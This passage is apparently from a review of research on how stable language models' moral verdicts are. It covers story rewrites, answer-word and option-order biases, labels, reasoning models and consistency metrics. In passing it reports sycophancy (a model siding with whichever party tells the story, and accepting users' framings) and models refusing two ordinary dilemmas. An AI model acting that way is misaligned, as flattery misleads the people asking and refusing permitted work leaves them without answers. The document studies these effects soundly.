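Only DeepSeek's flips are within the range that chance would produce. The flip rates of GPT-4.1 and Claude exceed even their own reported floors, which the average across models doesn't show. With five verdicts the ratio can rise to five sixths, but only if a model is equally likely to give any of the five. Even in that unrealistic case, chance would produce an overall flip rate of 6.9%, less than the observed 7.5%.

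Surface edits therefore seem to have a small effect of their own, probably between two and five percentage points. Deleting a sentence can remove a relevant fact, such as the narrator's weight in the story about body image, and a model may reasonably change its judgment in response. But adding an irrelevant sentence, typically about something like the weather, removes no facts, so missing facts can't explain its flip rate of 8.1%, the highest of the three edits.

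The flips were also concentrated in a minority of posts. Each post received twelve judgments after surface edits, three from each model, and in 59% of posts none of the twelve flipped. If every judgment had independently had a 7.5% chance of flipping, about 39% of posts would have had no flips.

Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant material. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, ran 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Remarks about irrelevant subjects did not sway the models. But presenting the arguments for and against an action in the opposite order changed 13% to 22% of judgments, depending on the model. Tennant and colleagues set the temperature to 0 but did not collect repeated runs, so an unknown part of these changes may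 come from the randomness that remains at that setting.

### Most "point-of-view" flips occur without a change in point of view

The point-of-view family contains two rewrites. One retells the post in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", and changed 27.3% of verdicts, more than any other edit. The other keeps the first person, which nearly all such posts already use, but removes Reddit references and slang and replaces the forum's question with "Am I at fault?" It changed 21.3% of verdicts.

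Narrative voice is probably not the main cause. Changing "I" to "the main person" in Dana's story would add only about six percentage points to the flip rate of a first-person rewrite. Most of the instability must come from something the two rewrites share. In both, Gemini rewrote the whole text instead of changing one sentence, the instructions no longer mentioned the forum, and the answer labels changed from the forum's "asshole" terms to versions of "at fault". The new labels change the question, because someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault but not necessarily an asshole. To measure the labels' effect, a researcher could test the original story with the new labels and the rewritten story with the old ones.

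Together, the two rewrites led to fewer verdicts that blamed only the narrator or only the other party, and more that blamed everyone or no one. Verdicts against the narrator were especially unstable. A point-of-view rewrite changed 42.3% of them, while a surface edit or a persuasive addition changed about 9%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that models treat the narrator's voice as evidence about the conflict. That may be part of the explanation, but models might also spread blame more readily when the labels no longer require them to call anyone an asshole.

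They also report that models explained third-person verdicts more confidently. They measured confidence by counting words such as "clearly" and subtracting the number of words such as "perhaps". This score rose by 0.082 per 100 words, or about one word in every 1,200. Each explanation was limited to one paragraph, so a reader would be unlikely to notice the change.

Many verdicts changed, but the net shift toward blaming the narrator was only about 2.5% of all judgments in this family. Of the 5,640 changed verdicts, 1,852 went from clearing the narrator to blaming the narrator, alone or with others, and 1,254 went the other way. The rest did not change whether the narrator was blamed, such as those that moved from "no one" to "the other party".

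This matters for interpreting a similar test of newer models. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, retold posts from the same forum in the third person and asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash for their views. A model that served as judge then decided which answer in each pair was softer on the person who wrote the post. Their index is

$$P(\text{first-person answer softer}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{no difference})$$

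so 0.5 means no net change. The three models scored between 0.47 and 0.50, which suggests that telling the story in one's own voice does not win systematic leniency from them. But a model that became softer on 15% of posts and harsher on another 15% would also score exactly 0.5. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models would score roughly 0.51 on such an index, with 24.3% of their verdicts changed. The result from Isley and colleagues therefore doesn't show whether newer models give steadier verdicts when someone retells a story.

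### Why self-justification backfired

The six persuasive additions leave the events alone and put something into the narrator's mouth:

| What the narrator adds | Meant to make the narrator look | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Admits having behaved this way before | Worse | 12.1% |
| Reports that others disapprove | Worse | 11.6% |
| Expresses guilt | Worse | 10.5% |
| Claims to have done nothing wrong | Better | 11.0% |
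| Complains that the other person always does this | Better | 10.6% |
| Reports that others approve | Better | 9.1% |

The flip rates are similar, but both kinds of addition moved more verdicts toward blaming the narrator than away from it. Additions meant to make the narrator look worse moved 1,931 verdicts toward blame and 601 away from it. Mentioning other people's disapproval had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Additions meant to help the narrator also moved more verdicts toward blame (1,404) than away from it (938). Adding a claim of innocence raised the share that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

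A general drift toward blame doesn't explain this, because the surface edits don't show one. Subtracting the other families' flips from the total leaves about 490 surface flips that cleared the narrator and 239 that implicated them.

One post shows how a claim of innocence can backfire. The narrator's girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. When she asked for Earl Grey, the narrator asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her to reconsider, and she felt judged. The post originally ended by asking whether it was wrong to question her decision, and three of the four models blamed no one. After an edit replaced that question with a statement that the narrator had done nothing wrong, three models blamed the narrator, and Claude called the behavior "paternalistic".

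Van Nuenen and Sachdeva explain this by saying that models respond to credibility. An admission of guilt goes against the speaker's interest, so it counts as honest, whereas a self-defense invites suspicion. This is plausible, and people often reason the same way. But the instructions for the edit also told Gemini to remove or replace statements such as "I probably overreacted", and in one printed example it deleted the narrator's remark about feeling bad for blowing up. A narrator who shows no remorse may deserve a harsher verdict than one who does, even if nobody doubts their honesty. A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding the claim of innocence only to posts that originally expressed no regret.

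### Verdicts a model was unsure of change most

If a model's verdict on a post already varies from run to run, almost any edit may appear to change it. To test how well this uncertainty predicts flips, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about a set of unedited posts fifteen times. They measured uncertainty as the normalised entropy of runs 2 to 15 and counted a flip whenever the verdict on an edited post differed from run 1. Including run 1 in the entropy could have created a spurious correlation, because an unusual verdict in that run would raise both the entropy and the number of flips.

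With the runs split, the correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Depending on the model, the fitted flip rate was 15% to 25% at an entropy of about 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4.

Splitting the runs doesn't remove the flips that chance produces on an uncertain post. If entropy is scaled to five verdicts and a model's answers are divided between two of them, an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35. Two answers to the identical post would then disagree about 45% of the time, which is within the fitted range for edited posts. At an entropy of 0.05, they would disagree only about 3% of the time. The rise in flips from the most certain posts to the least certain is therefore no larger than chance would produce. More surprisingly, 15% to 25% of verdicts flipped on posts where the model had seemed almost certain.

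Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, removed this background variation, though they studied a user's disagreement instead of a retelling. They asked models for 21 verdicts on each of 240 short moral stories, then replayed one of the model's answers followed by a user's contrary opinion. They measured how often the model changed its verdict and subtracted how often it did so in an identical conversation without the opinion. Uncertainty does make models easier to sway. Across ten newer models, the remaining effect was about 40 percentage points larger when at least 4 of the 21 verdicts had been on the minority side than when all 21 had agreed.

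Certainty reduced the effect of the user's opinion but did not eliminate it. When all 21 of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on a story had agreed, the opinion still raised its flip rate by 17.5 points. Such unanimous stories made up most of the 240, and Huang and Zhang found that they contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion influenced most. The opinion did not sway Claude Opus 5, even on stories it was unsure about.

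In the Reddit study, the least stable verdicts were those that blamed no one or everyone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that 54.0% of "no one at fault" verdicts and 50.6% of "everyone at fault" verdicts flipped after content edits, compared with 29.8% of verdicts against the narrator and 8.9% of those against the other party. This ranking is plausible, but the percentages don't match their other figures. Verdicts against the narrator flipped 42.3% of the time under two of the eleven edits and about 9% under the other nine, which averages 15%, not 29.8%.

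### Asking for the verdict in a different way

A further experiment left the stories alone and changed how the researchers asked for a verdict. In the main study, models gave the verdict first and then explained it in a paragraph. One alternative put the explanation first. Another moved the instructions to the system prompt, the standing directions that a developer gives a model before the user's message. A third removed the instructions and sent only the story, so that the model gave whatever advice it liked, and another model then classified the answer. On 100 unedited posts, the verdicts differed from those in the main format at these rates:

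| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | Free advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All models | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

The printed prompts show that the system-prompt version moved the instructions, shortened the definitions of the verdicts and asked for the answer in a fixed machine-readable format. Some of GPT-4.1's 39% could therefore come from the shorter definitions or the answer format. With 100 posts, the margin of error on that figure is about ten percentage points either way.

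Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the question matters more than any change to the story. However, the two experiments used different mixes of posts. The format experiment took 25 posts from each of four verdict categories, whereas 55.6% of verdicts in the full set blame the other party. Those verdicts are the most stable, so the format experiment gives too much weight to less stable ones. Changing the format altered 40.5% of verdicts against the other party in at least one of the alternatives, compared with about 80% in each of the other categories. The average is 71% when the categories are weighted equally, but about 58% when verdicts against the other party have the same share as in the full set.

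The verdicts are therefore sensitive to format, but the comparison with the story edits is unfair. Story edits changed 12.4% of verdicts in the full set of posts, and they would change more in a sample drawn equally from the four categories. If the 8.9% rate for verdicts against the other party is right, the remaining verdicts must flip about 17% of the time to produce the overall rate, and an equal sample would give at least 15%. The reported rates for the four categories would give 36%. Putting the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, which is between those figures, so it isn't clear that the order of verdict and explanation matters more than the story edits do.

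The 55% for free advice also depends on how well a classifier model can turn advice into a verdict. In a check on 59 answers, two people chose the same one of the five verdicts only 68% of the time (kappa 0.59). The classifier agreed with people even less (kappa 0.35 to 0.45), though kappa rose to between 0.79 and 0.90 when the only question was whether the narrator was to blame. The classifier also found no verdict in 40% of answers, while people found none in 15% to 19%. Much of the 55% could therefore reflect uncertainty about what the advice means.

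The drop in how often models blame the narrator is more convincing. They blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of verdicts in the main format, but in 9.2% of answers when giving free advice. Another 21.0% of the free answers contained no verdict, according to the classifier. Even if all of those had blamed the narrator, the total would be about 30%. Someone in Dana's position is therefore less likely to hear that she was at fault if she simply tells her story than if she asks the same model to choose a verdict. The free answers may just be more tactful, since sympathy and practical advice don't necessarily reflect a different judgment of who was wrong.

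### Models that reason before answering

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether models that write out their reasoning first depend less on the format. They used 1,200 texts, made up of the 100 originals and 1,100 edited posts, and three formats, leaving out free advice. In two of the comparisons, the reasoning and standard models were closely matched:

| Standard model | Same verdict in all three formats | Reasoning version | Same verdict in all three formats |
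|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.6% | DeepSeek R1 | 61.3% |

Gains of 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points are too small to suggest that reasoning solved the problem. OpenAI's o3-mini did much better than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% compared with 58.9%, but they are different models, so something other than reasoning may explain the whole gap. The same applies to the smaller lead of Alibaba's QwQ-32B over the larger Qwen2.5-72B.

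The models' written reasoning offers a possible explanation. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled about 9,800 pieces of this reasoning from Claude, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. In 58.3% of them, the model took a side within the first third of its analysis, before weighing both parties' positions. Only 28.4% contained a serious attempt to test the conclusion, for instance by making the best case for the person the model then blamed. Human annotators agreed fairly well with Gemini about whether a model took a side early (kappa 0.71), but less well about whether an attempt to test the conclusion was serious (kappa 0.58).

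Models reconsidered their reasoning most often on the posts where their verdicts were least stable. When a model reconsidered in all three formats, its verdicts agreed across them 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never reconsidered. Difficult posts probably caused both the reconsideration and the disagreement, because when one model reconsidered a post, others usually did too. The lower agreement therefore doesn't show that reconsidering made the verdicts worse.

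## How answer words, option order and labels change the verdict

Many moral studies ask for a one-word answer because it is easy to count, but the model's answer can then depend on the answer options as well as the story. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that most of the tested models tended to answer "no" to questions about moral dilemmas, even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite. The paper calls this a *yes-no bias*.

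### The bias toward "no"

In the first of their four studies, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample answered 22 problems. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the problems were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, and nine pitted self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people did.

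Omission bias, a preference for inaction, is easy to confuse with a bias toward "no". Suppose Dana is deciding whether to cancel a plan. If the question is "Should she cancel?", a model could answer "no" because of either bias. If the question is "Should she leave the plan as it is?", a model that favors inaction has to answer "yes", while a model that favors the word "no" will still answer "no". Cheung and colleagues used logically equivalent rewordings in a second study, with 474 people, and found both biases in the models.

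A third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. Even the least affected model's gap was about twice as large as people's.

The last study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version with extra training for use as a chatbot showed both biases, while the version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training is therefore the likely cause in Llama, but the study compared models from only one family, so the cause may differ in others.

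### How labels can create apparent values

Labels and option order can produce what look like moral preferences. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated a study by Takemoto in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare by choosing "Case 1" or "Case 2". With Llama 2 7B, they first got nearly the same results as Takemoto. When they replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

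Because the scenarios were unbalanced, a model that always picked the same option wrongly appeared to have preferences. When the two groups differed in size, Case 1, the first option, saved more people about 75% of the time. A model that always chose the first option would therefore seem to value saving more lives, and one that always chose the second would seem to prefer saving fewer.

Oh and Demberg then generated 50,000 balanced scenarios and tried other formats. In one, they swapped only the labels, so that Case 2 came first. In another, they kept the labels in their usual order and swapped the stories. Comparing the two shows what a model is following:

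| What decides the answer | Answers that change when the labels swap | Answers that change when the stories swap |
|---|---|---|
| The story | 0% | 0% |
| The label | 100% | 100% |
| The position | 0% | 100% |

Mistral 7B changed 10% of its answers when the labels were swapped and 78% when the stories were, so it mostly followed position. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for a label, but a model that followed labels would have changed most of its answers in both formats. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this comparison, changed 37% when the labels were swapped and 19% when the stories were. No mixture of the three rows gives a higher figure for labels than for stories, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the unusual numbering, with Case 2 printed before Case 1.

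Some of the changes are probably due to sampling randomness, because the temperature was 0.6. Four minor edits, such as new separators between sections, each changed between 10.9% and 11.7% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers. Such similar rates for unrelated edits suggest that much of the 11% comes from this randomness. Replacing the labels with letters changed 19.8% of answers.

The model gave the same answer in all 16 formats on only 12.6% of scenarios, but randomness could account for part of this inconsistency. If two runs of the same prompt disagreed 11% of the time, and this rate were the same for every scenario, all 16 answers would match on only about 38% of scenarios even if format had no effect.

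### Separating the word from its position

Suppose a model answers "no" to both "Do you approve of Dana's decision? Answer yes or no" and "Do you oppose Dana's decision? Answer yes or no". It may favor the word "no", favor whichever option comes last, or favor the negative verdict and so reject whatever the question proposes. All three explanations predict "no" to both questions, so repeating the questions would only confirm that the model keeps giving that answer.

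Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separates the explanations by crossing the question with the order of the options. Here are invented probabilities of a "yes" for the four forms:

| Question | "Answer yes or no" | "Answer no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of Dana's decision? | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Do you oppose Dana's decision? | 0.15 | 0.35 |

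Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model sides with Dana when doing so takes a "yes", and $p_-$ the probability when it takes a "no". For each order of the options, the stance $z$ and the bias $b$ are

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The stance and the bias both range from −1 to 1. With "yes" printed first, $p_+$ is 0.35 and $p_-$ is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, so the stance is 0.20 and the bias is −0.50. The model slightly favors Dana overall, but it is far more likely to favor her when the answer in her favor is "no" than when it is "yes". With "no" printed first, $p_+$ is 0.55 and $p_-$ is 0.65, so the stance is still 0.20, but the bias is only −0.10.

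Each word comes first in one of the two orders, so averaging the two biases cancels the effect of position. That average, −0.30, is the *word component*. Half the difference between the two biases, −0.20, is the *position component*, and its negative sign means a bias toward the last option. A researcher who used only the usual order would measure the sum of the two components, −0.50, which Huang calls the apparent bias.

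The word component still mixes the word "no" with the negative verdict. To separate them, Huang replaces the answers with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no", and reverses the letters' meanings in half the forms. Combining two questions, two letter meanings and two option orders gives eight forms. Across all eight, the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones measures *verdict attachment*. The share of As minus the share of Bs measures the effect of the letters, and the share of first options minus the share of last options measures the effect of position. Because the design is balanced, none of these effects distorts the measures of the others.

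The letters aren't perfectly neutral, because the instructions still contain the words "yes" and "no". This design cannot distinguish a model that favors the affirmative verdict from one that picks whichever letter is next to "yes".

### Huang's design and the share of variation due to chance

Huang's main data consist of 1,353,104 requests to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all at a temperature of 1. Most models ran with several reasoning settings, which gave 23 configurations. The 20 dilemmas set a cost-benefit choice, such as sacrificing one person to save others, against a moral rule. Nineteen came word for word from Cheung and colleagues, who had found that averaging hundreds of repeats per item did not remove the yes-no bias.

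To have a measure that did not depend on answer words, Huang also asked for ratings. A model rated how acceptable the cost-benefit action was, and separately rated the alternative. Twelve forms of each rating question combined two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings and two directions, so that 0 sometimes meant totally unacceptable and sometimes totally acceptable. With each rating $r_f$ converted to a 0-to-1 scale on which 1 is the most favorable, the graded stance is

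$$\theta = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f=1}^{12}\big[r_f(\text{action}) - r_f(\text{alternative})\big]$$

If a model always rated cancelling on the brother 3 out of 10 and keeping the promise 8 out of 10, $\theta$ would be −0.5. A stance near zero means the model rates the two actions about equally.

The ratings were fairly stable across forms. After Huang subtracted sampling randomness, the standard deviation between forms was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. The models' stances on different dilemmas covered 1.35 to 1.98 points of the two-point range, so changing the form rarely turned a strongly negative stance into a strongly positive one.

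Most of the variation that remained came from the forms. In the median configuration, repeats explained 9.8% of the variation across graded forms and the forms explained the rest. The highest share for repeats in any configuration was 27.9%. When Huang repeated a rating question, the model gave the same answer every time in 40% of cases. More repeats would therefore have added little, which agrees with the earlier analyses of variance components.

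These percentages describe variation in $\theta$ across forms, and each form had four or five repeats. If the calculation uses averages over those repeats, chance would account for roughly a third of the variation between single answers in the median configuration. The largest part of the variation between forms, 44.6%, came from whether the question asked if an action was acceptable, if it was right, or if one should do it. Some of this variation may be appropriate, because it can be acceptable for Dana to go to the concert without it being something she should do.

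Repeating a question on the same day also misses slower changes. In a side investigation, Huang put the same yes/no questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and again seven weeks later, under the same model name. One measure of the order effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, while a measure of the apparent yes-no bias stayed at −0.27. This comparison used only 11 matched groups of questions, but larger comparisons showed a similar reduction in the order effect.

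### A visible bias and a hidden one

Two configurations with reasoning turned off show why the letters matter:

| Component | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word component | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position component | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment with A and B | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had an apparent bias of −0.91, meaning it answered "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over questions that asked whether it approved and questions that asked whether it opposed. Most of this bias came from the word component. When letters replaced the words, the model had almost no bias toward either verdict, but it favored one of the two letters by 0.40.

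Luna looks nearly unbiased on the yes/no questions, even with the order balanced. But when the options were labelled A and B, it chose the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The result was similar with "1" and "2" (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39), so the bias does not depend on the letters A and B.

It is less clear why Luna's strong bias toward the affirmative disappears when it answers "yes" or "no" directly. An equally strong bias against the word "yes" could cancel it out, but Luna leaned toward "I do" when the labels were "I do" and "I do not". Translating a verdict into a code may itself cause the affirmative bias.

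The pull also depends on how the researcher reverses the question. Huang's main design changes one word, from "approve" to "oppose". In a further test, Huang replaced the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, for example by asking about the opposite action. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero with this many dilemmas, and its word component moved from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias hardly changed, from −0.91 to −0.96. Sonnet 4.5's strong "no" bias is therefore better established than Luna's affirmative bias.

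The models did not share a common bias. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4-mini leaned toward "yes" in some settings. The first version of Huang's paper, from July 2026, had concluded that no leading model favored a verdict as such, but that version did not include Luna. Huang did not test any of the four models in which Cheung and colleagues found a bias, so it remains unknown which components produced that bias.

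Reasoning before answering reduced the largest effects. With an 8,000-token reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. The components of apparent bias can also change while the total stays nearly constant. At higher reasoning settings, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, while its apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. Turning on a reasoning setting doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of its answers.

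Despite more than a million requests, each of these comparisons uses at most 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a veterinarian. Sonnet 4.5's result with letters uses only 11, because too many of its answers were unusable. Huang's simulations suggest that the 95% confidence intervals contain the true value only about 90% of the time on average, which matters little for a bias of −0.91 but more for effects close to zero. The dilemmas come from published research, so they are probably in the models' training data. The story texts never changed, so the results don't show how the models would react if the stories were retold.

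### Few flips can mean easy items

A bias can change a verdict only if the model is close enough to undecided. Oh and Demberg's results for Llama 3.1 70B show how much this matters. They compared the original format with two others in which the stories swapped places, one using the "Case" labels and one using letters. The three answers were not all the same in 4.3% of scenarios when the choice was between people and pets, and in 76.4% when it was between men and women. A study that made the same format changes but used only people and pets would have made the model look very robust.

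Huang models this with two parameters:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The *susceptibility* $m$ is how far a feature of the form, such as the answer word, shifts the model's stance. A negative $m$ for the answer word is a pull toward "no". The parameter $s$ measures *decisiveness*, and a smaller $s$ means a more decisive model, whose verdicts switch abruptly as its stance crosses zero. With $m = -0.2$ and $s = 0.2$, the same susceptibility has very different effects:

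| Graded stance $\theta$ | Chance of choosing the action when it takes "yes" | Chance when it takes "no" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.95 | −0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.04 |

At a stance of 0.8, both probabilities are saturated, or close to their maximum. A researcher who tested only such items would find a bias of −0.04 and could easily conclude that the wording did not affect the model. The models Oh and Demberg tested also did well across formats when one option killed people and the other spared everyone.

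Decisiveness, $s$, describes how a model's answer probabilities depend on its own ratings, so it is different from temperature. All of Huang's requests used the same temperature, but $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

Three configurations showed a small apparent bias, but for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had 17 of its 18 dilemmas near the point of indecision, where a bias would be easiest to see, and its susceptibility to the answer word was close to zero (−0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.09). Huang calls it genuinely robust, but this applies only to yes/no questions, because with letters it had a verdict attachment of +0.22. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near indecision, and the fit suggests that it was susceptible, with a pull toward "no" and an opposing pull toward the first option. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting was so decisive that 18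 dilemmas were too few to estimate its susceptibility well.

To test the fitted model, Huang predicted the biases of Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas before decoding its yes/no answers to them. The average predictions were close for both the word component (−0.44 predicted, −0.49 measured) and the position component (−0.37 predicted, −0.32 measured). Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. For position, assuming that the old average would hold was more accurate than using the fitted model. The formula explains well why easy items hide a bias, but it does not yet reliably predict a model's answer to a particular question.

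### Letting models answer in their own words

If the answer words and labels cause the problem, a researcher can leave them out. Huang asked the models what they would do and had them answer in free text, without "yes", "no" or a letter. Two other language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then classified each answer by the action chosen, if any.

The comparison of the two judges covered 23,035 answers from 21 of the 23 configurations. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of them. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, with a kappa of 0.985. In all 159 disagreements, one judge found a choice and the other found none. In Huang's separate check of 120 difficult cases, the human labels matched the judges' on nearly every choice. On whether there was a clear choice, they matched one judge 88% of the time and the other 78%.

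The method was much less reliable for the free-form advice on Reddit posts that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected. Huang's prompt removed the answer labels but still told the models that they had to choose a single course of action. It is also easier to tell from an answer which of two actions was chosen than which of several people was judged to be at fault. Studies of ordinary advice therefore can't assume the same 99% agreement.

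In the median configuration, free-text choices correlated at 0.87 with the graded ratings across dilemmas, and also at 0.87 with the yes/no stance once Huang had averaged over the balanced forms. A researcher who has to use fixed answers can therefore recover much the same ranking of dilemmas by balancing questions and option orders. But if a model's willingness to sacrifice someone rose by the same amount in every dilemma when it wrote freely, the correlation and the ranking would stay the same, while some of its verdicts could change.

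## Whether a more consistent model judges better

A model that answers "wrong" to every moral question gets the best possible value on every score described so far except kappa, which is undefined here. Its majority share and pairwise agreement are both 1, and its entropy and flip rate are both 0, because its verdict stays the same however a question is reworded. But it would also say that Dana was wrong to cancel on her brother, even though she did so because her daughter was in hospital.

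A test that can expose this model needs items in which a morally relevant fact changes and the verdict should follow. Suppose a researcher collects stories in which someone clearly did wrong, then writes two altered versions of each. One is a rewording, and the other adds a fact that excuses the person. With invented figures, three models might compare as follows:

| Model | Verdicts that change after a rewording | Verdicts that change after an excuse | Difference |
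|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "wrong" | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Responds mostly to the facts | 5% | 85% | 80 points |

The flip rate alone would rank the first model highest. The last column separates the third model from the other two.

Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model giving template-like answers would appear perfectly stable in their test. They asked eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. The lists with and without distractions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, while lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.57 to 0.69. The second comparison helps detect template answers, because a model that always gave the same list would score 1 on unrelated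 cases too. But a model could leave Dana's promise off its list because of a distraction and still pass this comparison, since the rest of the list would look much more like the original than like a list for some other case.

### Steady verdicts and responsive ones

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested both kinds of change in three simulated jobs for AI agents. In one, a support agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes. Other versions settled the matter by adding that everyone involved wanted the same option and the relevant authority permitted it.

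They calculate four scores. Stability $S$ is high if the model acts equally often under every wording. Monotonicity $M$ is high if its rate of acting moves in only one direction as the stakes rise, and decisiveness $D$ is high if that rate is far from 50%. The fourth score, Pareto viability, is $P = 2c - 1$, where $c$ is the share of correct choices in the settled versions. The overall score is

$$C = \big(S \cdot M \cdot D \cdot \max(0, P)\big)^{1/4}$$

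A model that acts regardless of the facts gets 1 for stability, monotonicity and decisiveness. But acting is correct in only half of the settled versions, so $c$ is 0.5, and both $P$ and $C$ are 0. Without the settled versions, this model would have a perfect score.

In a scenario about a financial company's data policy, neither of two models was both steady and responsive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave the customer the policy details, so its decisiveness was 1.0, but its $P$ was 0.43. It kept disclosing them after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 made the right choice in every settled version but scored low on the other three measures.

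Outside such settled cases, researchers have to decide which facts should change a verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) added context to 302 of the ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas. The additions spelled out the good that breaking a moral rule would do, described more vividly the suffering it would relieve, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker. Across 22 models, most of the resulting shifts were increases of 5 to 15 percentage points in the probability of breaking the rule. Sauter and Schirmer treat all three additions as morally relevant, but vivid wording such as "terrified screams" adds little information about what will happen, so a strict test of consistency could count the shift it causes as a framing effect. Replacing a stranger with a relative does change a fact, but philosophers disagree about whether it should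 matter.

They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Closeness shifted people's preferences most, by 12.2 points, whereas most models responded most strongly to the stated benefits. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as they did. GPT-4o-mini matched people's original preference on 65% of the dilemmas, and OpenHermes, a small older model, on 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts followed people's more closely for two of the three kinds of context. These comparisons are rough because, with only 20 dilemmas, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.8.

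### Training that made verdicts steadier

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to confirm that no action could satisfy both competing duties. For each dilemma, a small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight answers from the standpoint of each of five ethical theories. The same model compared the eight answers in pairs, in both orders, and training rewarded the answers that won. If the model picked a different answer when the order was reversed, the pair counted as a tie.

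They compared the trained model with the original, and also tried giving the original model four worked examples in the prompt instead of training it:

| Measure | Original model | After training | Original with four chosen examples | Original with four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
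| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

The first row comes from ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas. The sycophancy test presents everyday conflicts from both sides, and a model fails if it sides with the narrator both times. If Dana and her brother each described their quarrel, a failing model would tell both that they had done nothing wrong. Accepting the framing means answering within the user's premises instead of questioning them.

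Training halved the order flips, but sycophancy hardly changed, the model accepted the user's framing more often, and its accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8). The gain in consistency also did not carry over to judging which of two arguments was better. The model's preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9%.

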